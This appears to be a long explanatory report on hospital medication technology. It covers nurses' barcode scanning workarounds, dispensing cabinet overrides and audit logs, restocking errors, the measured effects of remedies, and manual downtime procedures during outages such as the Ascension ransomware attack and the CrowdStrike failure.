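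Staffing may not explain all of the first difference. The average number of patients per nurse ranged from four at one hospital to seven at another, but each hospital also had its own software and procedures. Van der Veen and colleagues also suggest that nurses use more workarounds on busy weekdays than on quiet Sundays. This finding is weak, because the raw share was about 70% on both Sundays and Mondays and lower on Saturdays, and the day mattered only in the statistical models.

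Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer ones. The share of drugs with barcodes also made no detectable difference, but the researchers compared only "at least 99%" with "less than 99%", and the confidence interval (0.47 to 3.15) is wide enough to include a large effect.

Procedures differed so much between the hospitals that the same act could be a workaround in one and correct in another. One hospital required nurses to scan every tablet, while two others told them to scan one and type in the quantity. At one hospital, if a patient was asleep or away, the nurse was supposed to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at 2 a.m. Some wards kept the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients on the medication cart. Several of these rules allow much the same shortcuts that Koppel and colleagues listed as workarounds. The 62.7% therefore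 measures how often nurses departed from local rules, not how often they acted unsafely.

### Later evidence from Norway and elsewhere

For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (2021), Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues observed 44 nurses in Norway giving 884 drugs to 213 patients on two medical wards. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* (2021) summarises the results. Nurses left 29% of the drugs and 20% of the wristbands unscanned. Some scanners were attached to the laptop on a bulky cart, and nurses with only one or two drugs to give often left the cart outside the room, so they could not scan the patient's wristband.

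The nurses also found that they could not assume the doses already in the cart were correct, so they checked them again by hand, which the scanner was supposed to make unnecessary. One nurse admitted to scanning during the study but not regularly otherwise, so the true rates of missed scans may have been higher.

Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. Eight of the studies described workarounds. Nurses saved empty vials to scan later, typed barcodes into the computer by hand, or worked in pairs in isolation rooms, with one giving the drug and the other scanning it. The range of countries suggests that workarounds are not limited to American hospitals or to one manufacturer. But the Koppel study is one of the 11, and the reviewers did not assess the quality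 of the others.

### Stock counts in a children's intensive care unit

A machine's design can prevent shortcuts. Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs*, studied a new cabinet in the intensive care unit of a Sydney children's hospital. They observed the medication room for 54 hours, interviewed 19 nurses and examined the cabinet's logs and the older paper registers.

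When nurses counted the drugs in the old safe, the register showed them how many there should be. A nurse who read "30" could write 30 when there were only 29, and a colleague might find the discrepancy three days later. The cabinet requires a blind count and asks for a recount if the number entered is wrong. One nurse's impression was that people now "actually check more", which is plausible because a guess would usually trigger a recount. At the London trust, Dalby and colleagues found that nurses also now count before they remove a drug, whereas they used to count what was left afterwards.

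The Sydney cabinet also created new workarounds. It could not hold liquids in multidose bottles, patients' own controlled drugs or drugs awaiting disposal, so the unit kept a safe and paper registers alongside it. One controlled drug needed refrigeration, but the cabinet's fridge opened for a single user, while the drawers for controlled drugs required two fingerprints. Staff recorded that drug on paper and had to use a workaround on the cabinet to reach it, which contributed to at least one reported incident. This was still an improvement, because the drug had previously been in an unlocked fridge.

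The researchers also saw nurses use the cabinet while a colleague was still logged in. The cabinet then records their actions under the colleague's name, which matters if the hospital later investigates a missing opioid.

Interviews alone would have given a misleading idea of how long it took to remove a controlled drug. Nurses thought the cabinet was quicker than the safe, but it took six minutes on average and the safe took four. The researchers warn against reading much into this, since the samples were small and the safe held different drugs, but the figures don't support the nurses' impression.

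### Violation or repair

Kuitunen and colleagues report that managers often interpret a workaround as unsafe noncompliance, while the nurses who use it say that it helps patients, saves time or avoids an unrealistic demand. Much of the dispute over RaDonda Vaught's conviction was between these two views. A hospital that treats workarounds as violations will remind, retrain and discipline its nurses, whereas one that treats them as repairs to a bad design will fix the scanners, wristbands and staffing.

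The Dutch results suggest that workarounds came more from a shortage of time than from carelessness, since they were linked to the number of patients per nurse. Workarounds occurred in 63% of administrations, too many for a few careless nurses to account for. Experience made no detectable difference, though it probably would have made some if carelessness were the main cause. Many of the obstacles were also real, such as missing wristbands.

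But interpreting workarounds as repairs doesn't fit every cause. Some nurses did not read labels because they trusted the scanner to catch any mistake, although nothing was broken or missing. This is closer to automation bias than to either interpretation. Others did not know the hospital's policy or thought scanning was unimportant. The Norwegian nurse who scanned mainly while researchers were watching evidently had a working scanner.

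A repair can also be worse than the fault. Patient Safety Solutions describes a nurse who found a smudged drug label and copied the label from the ordering system instead. The smudge was a real obstacle, but the software was then comparing the order with a copy of itself. Similarly, the proper repair for a missing wristband is a new one. A barcode on the doorframe solves the problem for one dose, but it also saves time on every later one, so it may stay there long after the patient has a new wristband.

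Workarounds used to save time are harder to classify. Koppel and colleagues linked slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. A nurse who skips a scan to save time is breaking a rule, but may be short of time because the hospital has assigned one nurse to seven patients, so both readings are partly right. Overall, the repair reading explains more of the known causes, though much of the evidence for it comes from nurses, who have a reason to blame the equipment.

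Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, suggest judging a workaround by whether it leaves the safety check intact. The check requires the nurse to confirm that the barcode belongs to the patient, use it to open the patient's record, and scan the drug against that record, all before giving the drug and for one patient at a time. If a wristband has come off but the nurse confirms the patient's name and date of birth against it before scanning, every comparison still takes place. If the nurse selects the patient from a list on the screen, one comparison is missing. An earlier study of electronic ordering, *Evaluating the medication process in the context of CPOE use* (Niazkhani, Pirnejad and colleagues, 2011), also found that some workarounds protected patients and others endangered them.

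Even following every required step does not catch a wrong order, such as one a doctor entered in the wrong patient's record. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse who recognised such orders from knowing the patient.

This test is more useful to a hospital than deciding whom to blame, because a workaround can let a drug reach the wrong patient even when the nurse had a good reason for it. Blame may also make the problem harder to see. In the studies that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, staff described comparisons of scanning performance between nurses and wards as a barrier to using the system properly. If a hospital ranks nurses by how often they scan, they can easily raise their rank by scanning copied wristbands.

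### Whether workarounds cause errors

Skipping a scan only removes a chance to catch an earlier mistake, such as picking up the wrong drug. Workarounds almost certainly let some errors through this way, because the scanners at the East Coast hospitals were stopping mismatches. But we can't estimate how many from the Dutch odds ratio of 3.06.

Part of the association between workarounds and errors may come from how they are defined. The Dutch protocol gives "nurse forgets patient or gives medication twice" as an example of a workaround, but both are also errors. Omissions made up 78% of the errors in the study, and omitted doses usually go unscanned, as they did in the Rotterdam study by Jessurun and colleagues. If the observers also recorded those doses as "nothing scanned", workarounds and errors would be associated regardless of how safe workarounds are.

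A heavy workload could also cause both workarounds and errors. Suppose nurses give 1,000 doses on busy wards and 1,000 on quiet ones. They use workarounds for 85% of doses on the busy wards and 45% on the quiet ones, roughly the Dutch figures for high and low numbers of patients per nurse. Suppose also that 20% of doses on the busy wards and 4% on the quiet wards contain an error, whether or not the nurse uses a workaround.

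With a workaround: 170 + 18 = 188 errors in 1,300 doses (14.5%)

Without a workaround: 30 + 22 = 52 errors in 700 doses (7.4%)

The odds ratio in this example is about 2.1, even though workarounds have no effect. The researchers adjusted for several differences between rounds, but the adjustments planned in the protocol did not include the number of patients per nurse. Workload would have to matter even more than in the example to produce an odds ratio of 3.06 by itself, so it probably does not explain the whole association, but workload and the omissions together could explain much of it.

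An unscanned dose and an error can also share a cause. If the pharmacy fails to send a drug, the nurse has nothing to scan and the patient misses a dose.

A trial could separate these explanations. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which pharmacy technicians give the drugs instead of nurses. But technicians may be better at handling medicines anyway, so fewer errors would not necessarily be due to fewer workarounds. A more informative trial would give wireless scanners and durable wristbands to randomly chosen wards, leave their staffing unchanged, and count only the errors that a scan can catch.

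## What cabinet records show about overrides and restocking

A dispensing cabinet records every removal, while observers can follow a nurse for only a few rounds. Hospitals can use these records to see how often staff on each ward take drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The records are much less useful for learning why a nurse used an override or whether the patient could have waited, and they cannot show that a compartment holds the wrong drug.

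### What a cabinet logs

For each transaction, a cabinet typically stores the user's name, the patient selected, the drug, the quantity, the date and the time. It also stores the type of transaction, such as a removal, return, refill or count, and a profiled cabinet marks which removals were overrides. The pharmacy can then calculate a rate for each ward, drug or nurse:

override rate (%) = overrides ÷ all removals × 100

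To learn more, the pharmacy has to match the cabinet's log with the patient's electronic record, which shows when the doctor entered the order, the pharmacist approved it and the nurse recorded the dose.

Differences in override counts between wards can come from the cabinets' settings. At the hospital system that American Nurse describes, the recovery unit, emergency department and special procedures unit had the most overrides, but they also used non-profiled cabinets, whose ordinary removals can be mistaken for overrides in the data.

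### How many overrides were necessary

Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, tested whether overrides got drugs to patients sooner. An override saved no time if the pharmacist had approved the order by the time the nurse gave the drug. In ten weeks of records from the emergency department of a 343-bed children's hospital, they found 445 overrides and analysed 99.

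Nurses typically used the override about four minutes after the doctor entered the order. The pharmacist's review also took a median of four minutes, and patients received the drug after about eight. Jung and colleagues judged about 27% of the overrides unnecessary by this test.

The 27% is a rough figure. On average, the pharmacist approved the order four minutes before the nurse gave the drug, which suggests a higher share, although a few very late doses could produce that average. The 99 overrides may also be unrepresentative. If a doctor calls out an order during a resuscitation, for example, there may be no order time to compare with. And a nurse busy with an emergency may record the dose some minutes after giving it, which would make a necessary override look unnecessary.

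In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues reviewed all 59 overrides made at an American psychiatric hospital between May and July 2006 and assessed each by the patient's symptoms and the doctor's order. The most common reason was acute agitation (28 cases), where waiting can be dangerous. They judged 50 overrides appropriate and found errors in nine. Three of the nine had no documented order, two involved the wrong drug, two the wrong dose and one the wrong route, and one patient received a drug despite an allergy warning. In six of the 59 cases nobody had documented why the patient needed the drug, which makes the division between appropriate overrides and errors less clear.

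Nurses also scanned only 63% of drugs and 58% of patients' wristbands after an override, compared with about 97% normally. The urgency that leads nurses to skip the pharmacist's review also seems to lead them to skip the bedside scan, just when the scan ought to matter most. A hospital that counts on one check to make up for the other will therefore overestimate its protection.

Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of 470 overrides, in which 55 removals did not match a doctor's order. For 47 of these, the problem was documentation, such as a spoken order that staff had not recorded properly. The other eight (1.7% of all overrides) were errors or near misses. The two studies' error rates, 1.7% and 15% of overrides, differ partly because the studies counted different things. Neither study gives the error rate for drugs that nurses took after a pharmacist's review, so they cannot show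 how much risk an override adds.

Individual cases do show what pharmacist review can catch. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient with a documented penicillin allergy who received two doses of a related antibiotic, one in the emergency department and one on a ward. Nurses took both doses from cabinets before a pharmacist reviewed the order and noticed the allergy. The patient had no serious reaction.

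Hospitals often check whether overrides followed policy rather than whether they were needed. In *Audit and Evaluation of Medication Overrides at a Tertiary Care Center*, Hon (2024) audited one randomly chosen day at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh and found that 84% of 95 overrides complied. To comply, a nurse had to give the drug and link its removal to an order, both within an hour. A nurse could do both for a routine tablet that could have waited for the pharmacist, so a high compliance rate doesn't mean that the overrides were necessary.

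### How the emergency route becomes routine

Slow review is the most obvious reason for overrides. In a survey of nurses in Qatar, *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, most found the wait for an order to appear on the cabinet acceptable, but nurses complained in 37 written comments that it was slow, especially for urgent drugs. An override lets a nurse take the drug without that wait. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) describes a nurse whose patient was in pain while a pharmacist was querying an order for slow-release oxycodone. The nurse used an override to take the drug and gave it to the patient. The pharmacist then found that the patient normally took the immediate-release form.

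A nurse who finds a compartment empty may try another ward's cabinet or take a different strength of the drug, and either may require an override. Jung and colleagues cite a study by Lichtner and colleagues of a children's intensive care unit where the cabinet kept running out because its counts were wrong. Pharmacy staff there blamed nurses for not following the data entry rules. Correcting a count takes a nurse time and mostly benefits whoever needs the drug next, so nurses have little reason to do it on a busy shift.

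In an emergency department study summarised by Jung and colleagues, Repella and colleagues (2022) suggest that overrides increased partly because written procedures conflicted and staff were unsure which overrides the hospital allowed. They recommend regularly reviewing which drugs are open to override and sharing the override data with nurses and doctors.

Delay doesn't explain every unnecessary override, though. In the department that Paterson and colleagues studied, going through the pharmacist typically took about as long as using the override. Nurses there may have learned on busier days not to wait, and kept the habit.

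Experience gives nurses little reason to drop it. If 1.7% of overrides involve an error or near miss, as in the study of 470, a nurse who uses 20 overrides has a good chance of seeing no problem at all:

0.983²⁰ ≈ 0.71, or 71%

This assumes that errors are independent and that the nurse notices each one. Many errors go unnoticed, so the real chance of seeing no problem is probably higher. But the nurse sees the time saved on every occasion.

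In Pennsylvania, Grissinger found 449 reports of errors involving cabinet overrides in two years. Among all override reports, including those involving other technology, less than a quarter came from intensive care units and emergency departments, where urgent need is most common. Ordinary medical and surgical wards had the most reports. This suggests that many overrides happen outside emergencies, but those wards also have more beds, and the reports don't give a rate for either group of units.

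### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose that an emergency ward and a surgical ward each have an override rate of 6%. The figures below are invented.

| | Emergency ward | Surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Removals in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Time until a pharmacist approves an order | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Overrides for patients who could not wait 10 minutes | 48 | 6 |
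| Overrides for patients who could wait 10 minutes | 12 | 54 |

On the surgical ward, the 54 overrides are mostly for pain relief and first doses of antibiotics, which nurses give about 30 minutes after the order. These patients could wait 10 minutes but should not wait 50. If the pharmacy cut its review time to 10 minutes, the ward would need only six overrides, a rate of 0.6%. Faster review would help the emergency ward much less. Its rate cannot safely fall below 4.8%, because 48 of its patients cannot wait even 10 minutes.

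If the hospital instead told both wards to halve their overrides, surgical patients would wait longer in pain and some emergency patients would get life-saving drugs late.

The test that Paterson and colleagues used would also mislead the hospital here, because it makes overrides look more necessary when the pharmacy is slower. Suppose nurses on the emergency ward give the 12 less urgent drugs after 15 minutes, by which time a pharmacist has approved them. The test would count 12 of 60 overrides (20%) as unnecessary there, but none on the surgical ward, where every dose reaches the patient before the review is finished.

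A hospital therefore needs to know how long review takes and which drugs nurses are taking from the cabinet, as well as the override rate. The rate at which people bypass an AI agent's permission prompts would be similarly ambiguous, since it could reflect urgent work or slow approval.

### What the logs miss

A cabinet's log is only as accurate as what users enter. Clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) often use non-profiled cabinets. On one common cabinet model, a nurse can take a drug under a generic code such as "Floor Stock" instead of a patient's name. This is not an override, but it leaves a similar gap in the record.

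The VA inspector general's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025) covers about 23,500 removals made under generic codes in six months, all of drugs or items that the inspectors considered at high risk of theft, waste or abuse. The inspectors asked 39 facilities to trace a sample of 148 removals to the patients who received the drugs. From this sample, they estimate that facilities could not trace about 10,900 of the 23,500 removals (46%).

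About 8,700 of the untraceable removals were of propofol, a sedative used in surgery. Nurses often took a day's supply at once. Some facilities could list everyone who had received propofol that day but could not say who had received which dose. Some records showed a patient receiving the drug before anyone had taken it from the cabinet.

Some of this came from the screen's design. Nurses at one facility said they often chose the generic code because it was listed first, above the patients' names. Another facility moved the code to the bottom of the list and found that staff used it less.

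Cabinet records can also name the wrong user. In the Finnish survey by Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 94% of nurses in the anaesthesia and surgical unit agreed that colleagues removed drugs from the cabinet every day while someone else was logged in. In intensive care, 48% agreed. More than a third of the surgical nurses said they were logged in under their own name for no more than two in ten uses. If a hospital ranked these nurses by their recorded overrides, the nurse with the most might be whoever logged in at the start of the shift.

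Old data may also be missing. Staff at VA facilities that used another model of cabinet told the inspectors that local servers generally kept the cabinet data for only 90 days. Unless it keeps a copy elsewhere, a hospital with such a system cannot compare this winter's overrides with last winter's.

### Restocking errors

The log records which drug should be in a compartment, so somebody has to open it to find a restocking error. Miller and colleagues cite a study that checked 2,858 drawers in ten cabinets. It found the wrong single-dose drug in 67 drawers (2.3%), the wrong bulk drug in 10, and expired drugs in another 10. The researchers blamed the pharmacy for the bulk and expired drugs. They attributed the 67 single-dose errors to nurses and the cabinets together, because a dose that a nurse had put in the right place could fall between drawers.

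Restocking deserves a strong check because one error can affect several patients, as it did in Indianapolis. But most hospitals don't have a second person watch it, even for controlled drugs. In *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, only 17% of health systems and 36% of single hospitals said a witness verified restocking.

Barcode scanning can do part of this work. Helmons, Dalton and Daniels (2012), in *Effects of a direct refill program for automated dispensing cabinets*, studied 26 cabinets at a 386-bed teaching hospital. In September 2009 the hospital arranged for its wholesaler to deliver drugs already packed for the cabinets, and began to use barcode scanning for refills. The researchers counted the errors in refilled pockets before and after the change:

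Before: 62 ÷ 6,829 = 0.91%

After: 8 ÷ 3,855 = 0.21%

The error rate fell by 77%, or about seven fewer errors per 1,000 refills, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The hospital changed the packing and the scanning together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The study also had no comparison group, but the fall is large and the explanation is straightforward.

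The type of drawer also seems to matter. Before the change, 38 of the 54 wrong drugs, strengths or forms were in drawers that held several drugs, as were three of the five that remained afterwards. Even after a scan confirms the right drug, the technician can still drop it into the neighbouring compartment.

### New errors from the machines

In *Impact of drug storage systems* (2018), Berdot and colleagues compared two Paris teaching hospitals, one with cabinets on its wards and one with traditional shelves and cupboards. The hospital with cabinets reported no events caused by storage errors, and the other reported nine. Events involving the computer system were more common with the cabinets, as the researchers had expected. Because these are reported events, the counts are weak evidence of how many storage errors occurred. The difference in the type of error is more believable, because traditional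 storage has no software that can fail.

*Automated Dispensing Cabinet Functionality Expansion to Reduce Controlled Substance Inventory Discrepancies* (Rhodes et al., 2022) found a similar trade-off within one hospital, at the University of Chicago. The study covers eight cabinets and 64,040 removals of controlled drugs over 18 months. The hospital moved heavily used drugs into cassettes that release doses, rather than pockets that open for the nurse to take them, and the share of removals from cassettes rose from 16% to 72%.

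Count discrepancies, in which the number a nurse enters in a blind count differs from the cabinet's figure, fell from 11 to 7 per 1,000 removals, but dispensing errors by the cassettes rose to about 28 per 1,000. The change may be worthwhile despite these numbers if a nurse can see at once that a cassette has released the wrong number of tablets, since a count discrepancy may mean that an opioid disappeared hours ago. To judge this, the hospital would need to know how many cassette errors nurses caught before giving a dose.

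Most count discrepancies are probably not thefts, though this cannot be confirmed from the logs alone. Anyanwu and Egwim (2016), in *The Prevalence and Determinants of Controlled Substance Discrepancies*, found 2,468 discrepancies in 367,799 controlled drug transactions at a Houston hospital in 2013, a rate of 0.67%. Just over half arose when someone took out a drug for a patient. Under the hospital's policy, a discrepancy is "false" if it can be explained, for instance as a miscount, and "true" if it remains unexplained after an investigation, but the data did not separate the two.

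The policy also attributes a discrepancy to the user before the one who discovered it. This is reasonable when every user counts, but the wrong person can be blamed if an intermediate user miscounts or works under a colleague's login. Discrepancies were most common on Wednesdays, when the hospital usually did its inventory. The extra counting would reveal more discrepancies even if staff were no more careless that day.

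### Remedies with and without measured effects

ISMP's 2019 guidelines cover nine core safety processes, according to Dalby and colleagues. Much of the advice is sensible, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few of the common remedies, usually by counting overrides rather than errors or patient harm.

ISMP advises requiring at least five letters to search for a drug in a cabinet, based on how drug names are spelled and on reports of mix-ups. In KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, says the rule would almost entirely eliminate these errors because few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five letters. His reasoning is persuasive for many pairs of drugs. For example, one nurse typed three letters and took ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anaesthetic ketamine,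 and a fourth letter would have separated them. But the article includes no error rates from before and after a hospital adopted the rule.

The rule also delays nurses who misspell a drug's name. Nurses at Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, so often that the chain put up reminders of the spelling. Near Atlanta, the nurse Michelle Lehner left the hyphen out of Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, and spent almost 20 minutes looking for it before taking it from an old cart kept for power cuts. Better search software could probably prevent most such delays without a return to two-letter searches. When the article appeared in 2022, one of the two main manufacturers offered the five-letter search but left it off by default, and the other had not yet released it.

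After the Vanderbilt death, Taylor and colleagues recommended taking paralytic drugs out of cabinets and limiting access to trained staff, as Jung and colleagues report. This is also expert advice, and its effect has not been measured. Removing the drugs is probably the most reliable way to prevent that particular mix-up, since a nurse cannot take a drug by mistake if the cabinet doesn't hold it. But doctors need paralytics within minutes when they put a patient on a ventilator, so emergency departments and intensive care units must keep them nearby. The case for removal is much stronger on wards where nobody puts patients on ventilators.

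Hospitals differ widely in how many drugs they put on their override lists for urgent use. The psychiatric hospital had cut its list to 23 drugs before Miller and colleagues began their study, and they still found nine errors in 59 overrides. Allegheny General had 269 drugs on its list, and Hon recommended removing 93. A general hospital needs more emergency drugs than a psychiatric one, but that hardly explains a list more than ten times as long.

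An override list can also be hard to maintain. Another 2022 study by Rhodes and colleagues, summarised by Jung and colleagues, describes a pharmacist-led review that cut the cabinet settings staff had to maintain from 5,600 to 541. The number of drugs approved for override rose from 80 to 106. Having fewer settings is an improvement because it gives staff fewer chances to leave a cabinet with settings that don't match the hospital's policy, but it is not evidence of fewer overrides or errors.

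*Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* provides the best test of an override list. It covers 1,783 overrides, mainly of controlled drugs and antibiotics, over 60 weeks in a surgical intensive care unit at a large VA hospital. The hospital introduced one-to-one teaching for nurses, an override list and limits on nurses' override access. The study compared the trend in overrides before and after each change (an interrupted time series). Neither the list (p = 0.37) nor the limits overall (p = 0.41) had a detectable effect, although the limits did reduce overrides for fentanyl infusions, the most common kind.

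In the same study, overrides fell clearly after one-to-one teaching (p < 0.0001), and the fall lasted. This is surprising because safety specialists usually expect more from changing a machine than from reminding its users. The teaching seems to have come first, which would have left fewer unnecessary overrides for the later changes to prevent. One-to-one teaching also takes much more effort than a poster or an email. Late in the study, the monthly override rate for all drugs fell from 7.63% to 2.90%. The study had no control unit, and a lower override rate would not be an improvement if patients waited longer for urgent drugs.

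The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to review whether overrides were appropriate, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides*. A review can find errors that ward staff missed. In one of Grissinger's cases, a nurse misread the figure 2 in a comment about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as a 2 mg dose. The nurse used an override to remove the drug from the cabinet without an order. A pharmacist found the mistake in the next day's override report, too late to stop that dose but in time to prevent another.

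The effects of review are encouraging, but they were measured at single hospitals without control groups. At Mount Sinai Beth Israel in New York, a pharmacy team began comparing the cabinets' records of controlled drugs with patients' records daily. NADDI's *A daily audit of EHR and dispensing machines revealed documentation mistakes* reports that mismatches fell from 33% of transactions to 13% in about four months. Many of the mismatches were documentation mistakes, so the fall mostly shows better records.

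At one VA facility, use of generic codes fell from 30% of transactions to 4%, according to its pharmacy chief. The facility had increased monitoring, limited which drugs staff could take under a code, and connected the cabinets to the pharmacy system so that patients' names appeared automatically at check-in. The connection may well account for most of the drop, because it made the correct choice easier than the workaround. The pharmacy chief had no authority over the nurses and doctors who used the codes, and had earlier asked them to stop, without success.

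Someone also has to do the reviews. Of the 137 VA facilities with written guidance on cabinets, 121 had no procedure for monitoring generic codes. VA OIG found that only one of the other 16 could show it was following its procedure. Until the inspectors asked for evidence, one pharmacy chief didn't know that nobody had been doing the reviews.

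## Outages and the return to manual work

When a dispensing machine or its network fails, everyone on the ward has to work without it at the same time, whereas a nurse who uses a workaround can usually still use the machine for the next dose. Hospitals prepare for outages with downtime procedures, which cover any period when the computer systems are unavailable. The few studies that counted errors during an outage are small, and most other accounts describe delays, crashed computers or what staff remember.

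### What stops and what staff do instead

The effect of a failure depends on which part of the system fails.

| What fails | What stops | What staff do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record system | Electronic orders, allergy and dose warnings, bedside barcode scanning | Write orders on paper, and compare wristbands and labels by eye |
| Link between the record and the cabinet | New orders reaching the patient profile | Take drugs without an up-to-date profile |
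| Cabinet | Normal access to the drugs inside | Unlock the drawers by hand, or fetch drugs from the pharmacy |
| Pharmacy robot | Automatic picking and packing | Pick the drugs by hand |

A cabinet that has lost only its network connection can usually keep dispensing from the last profile it received. But that profile soon goes out of date, because it lacks new orders and still lists drugs that doctors have stopped. The pharmacy can instead let nurses take any drug in the cabinet, but they then lose the protection of a reviewed list, as Vanderbilt's nurses did when they used overrides after a records upgrade.

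If the cabinet loses power or its software crashes, someone has to open the drawers by hand, usually with a key held by the pharmacy or a senior nurse. The cabinet doesn't record who took what from a drawer opened this way, so staff write each removal on a paper sheet. Some wards, including one near Atlanta with an old cart for power cuts, also keep common drugs outside the cabinet.

Nurses also need to know what each patient should receive. Many record systems save a copy of the drug lists at intervals, and staff can read or print it when the main system is down. Doctors write any later orders on paper. Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, describes a staff member who fetched a "downtime box" of blank forms at the start of an outage. The box held separate forms for admissions, blood tests, X-rays and nurses' assessments, and staff had to fax each medication order to the pharmacy.

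When the system returns, staff have to copy the paper records into it (reconciliation), and mistakes are easy to make. For example, a nurse gives a painkiller at 2 p.m. and records it on paper, and the system comes back at 4 p.m. Until somebody enters the dose, the screen shows it as overdue, and a nurse on the next shift may give it again. The cabinet's stock counts are also wrong until somebody recounts the drawers.

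### Errors and delays that researchers counted

*A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) examines an unplanned failure of the intensive care record system at King's College Hospital in London. Staff moved all prescribing and administration to paper, working from an offline copy of the patients' charts. Pharmacists double-checked the handwritten charts, but the timing of the failure kept them from doing so consistently. The researchers later compared the paper charts with the electronic prescriptions for 47 patients and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy.

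This is about one error for every two patients, but intensive care patients receive many drugs. If each had 15 on the chart, 26 errors would be under 4% of the entries. Without a count from ordinary days, it is also unclear how many of the errors the outage caused. The missing allergy is worrying even as a single case, because the software that would normally warn about the allergy was also down.

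An outage can also use up much of the time that automation saves. Fox, Misko and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of automated dispensing cabinets and inventory robots*, timed pharmacy technicians at Fiona Stanley Hospital in Perth, Australia, for two weeks before and two weeks after the hospital installed cabinets on the wards and robots in its main drug store. The machines failed during the second period, and the technicians went back to manual procedures. The average time for a weekly supply to a ward or other clinical area was:

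With the outage included: 73.1 minutes before, 68.6 after (6% less, p = 0.567)

With the outage excluded: 74.3 minutes before, 63.2 after (15% less, p = 0.019)

One failure therefore removed more than half of the apparent saving. But two weeks is too short to show how often the machines fail. The second line is closer to a normal week if such a failure happens once a year, and the first line is closer if it happens every fortnight.

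The researchers also counted mistakes in picking drugs, which fell from 11 (0.43%) to 4 (0.21%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090), though Jung and colleagues list it as a benefit of the machines. The published summary has no separate error count for the outage, so it shows that manual work was slower but not whether it was less accurate.

A hospital is less exposed to outages if it never automates its most urgent work. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes a robot that carried drugs from the pharmacy to the wards and sometimes stopped because of faults in its power supply or cart. The robot did not carry controlled drugs or drugs that patients needed immediately. Staff delivered those by another route every day, so they didn't have to improvise when the robot broke down.

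### Ascension and CrowdStrike

On 8 May 2024, a ransomware attack hit Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 American hospitals. Staff lost access to electronic records, some phones, and the systems for ordering tests and drugs. They wrote notes by hand and carried orders to other departments in person, according to KFF Health News' *Paper Charting, Hand-Delivered Orders* (2024). Ascension said on 14 June, 37 days after the attack, that it had restored the records across its network.

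More than a dozen doctors and nurses described the effects to reporters for KFF Health News' *Experts* (2024). Marvin Ruckle, a newborn intensive care nurse in Kansas, nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse also in Kansas, nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug, an error that a scan would normally have caught. A doctor in Detroit said that, after a paperwork mix-up, staff gave a man another patient's narcotic and he ended up on a ventilator. A nurse in Michigan said a woman died after staff waited four hours for lab results that never came.

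These accounts are believable because they describe the mistakes one would expect without scanning or electronic orders. But privacy laws kept the reporters from checking them against medical records, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them. Like incident reports, they don't show how often such errors happen. The article's closest measure of harm is a finding by University of Minnesota researchers that hospital patients are more likely to die during a cyberattack. That finding covers everything an attack disrupts, including tests and transfers, so it doesn't show how many patients die from medication errors.

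A broader outage came in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed Windows computers around the world. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, 45,000 computers crashed and staff moved to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. The same article cites a 2025 study in the medical journal JAMA that found network disruptions at 759 hospitals. These figures measure the size of the disruption and don't show whether patients were harmed.

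Lancaster General Health in Pennsylvania avoided a full return to paper. The failure affected its records, staff phones and remote pharmacy units and crashed its ordinary desktop computers, but computers that displayed a desktop running on a central server still worked. Penn Medicine, which Lancaster belongs to, credits this mix of computers with keeping the hospital running. Spare ordinary desktops would probably have crashed too.

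Ascension's outage lasted 37 days, much longer than most hospitals had planned for. John Clark, a senior pharmacist at the University of Michigan's health system, told KFF Health News that most emergency plans cover one to three days. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to prepare to lose critical technology for at least four weeks, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2024). As of June 2024, no federal rule required hospitals to prepare for cyberattacks, KFF Health News reported.

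### Whether people can still do the work by hand

A downtime procedure works only if staff can do the job without the machine. After the CrowdStrike failure, a commentator in TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* warned that "we must not forget how to manually do the same functions". There is little evidence from nursing and pharmacy that people do forget. In the Penn Medicine outage, most of the nurses and junior doctors had never used paper, so they had no old skill to lose and depended on colleagues who remembered working on paper or had practised it in a drill.

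Watson's experience at Ascension suggests that losing the means to deliver paper orders may be a bigger problem than losing the skill to write them. She had charted on paper for about half her career, but found that working on paper after the attack was "by no means the same". Hospitals used to have ways of getting paper orders to other departments quickly, but she said those were gone by 2024.

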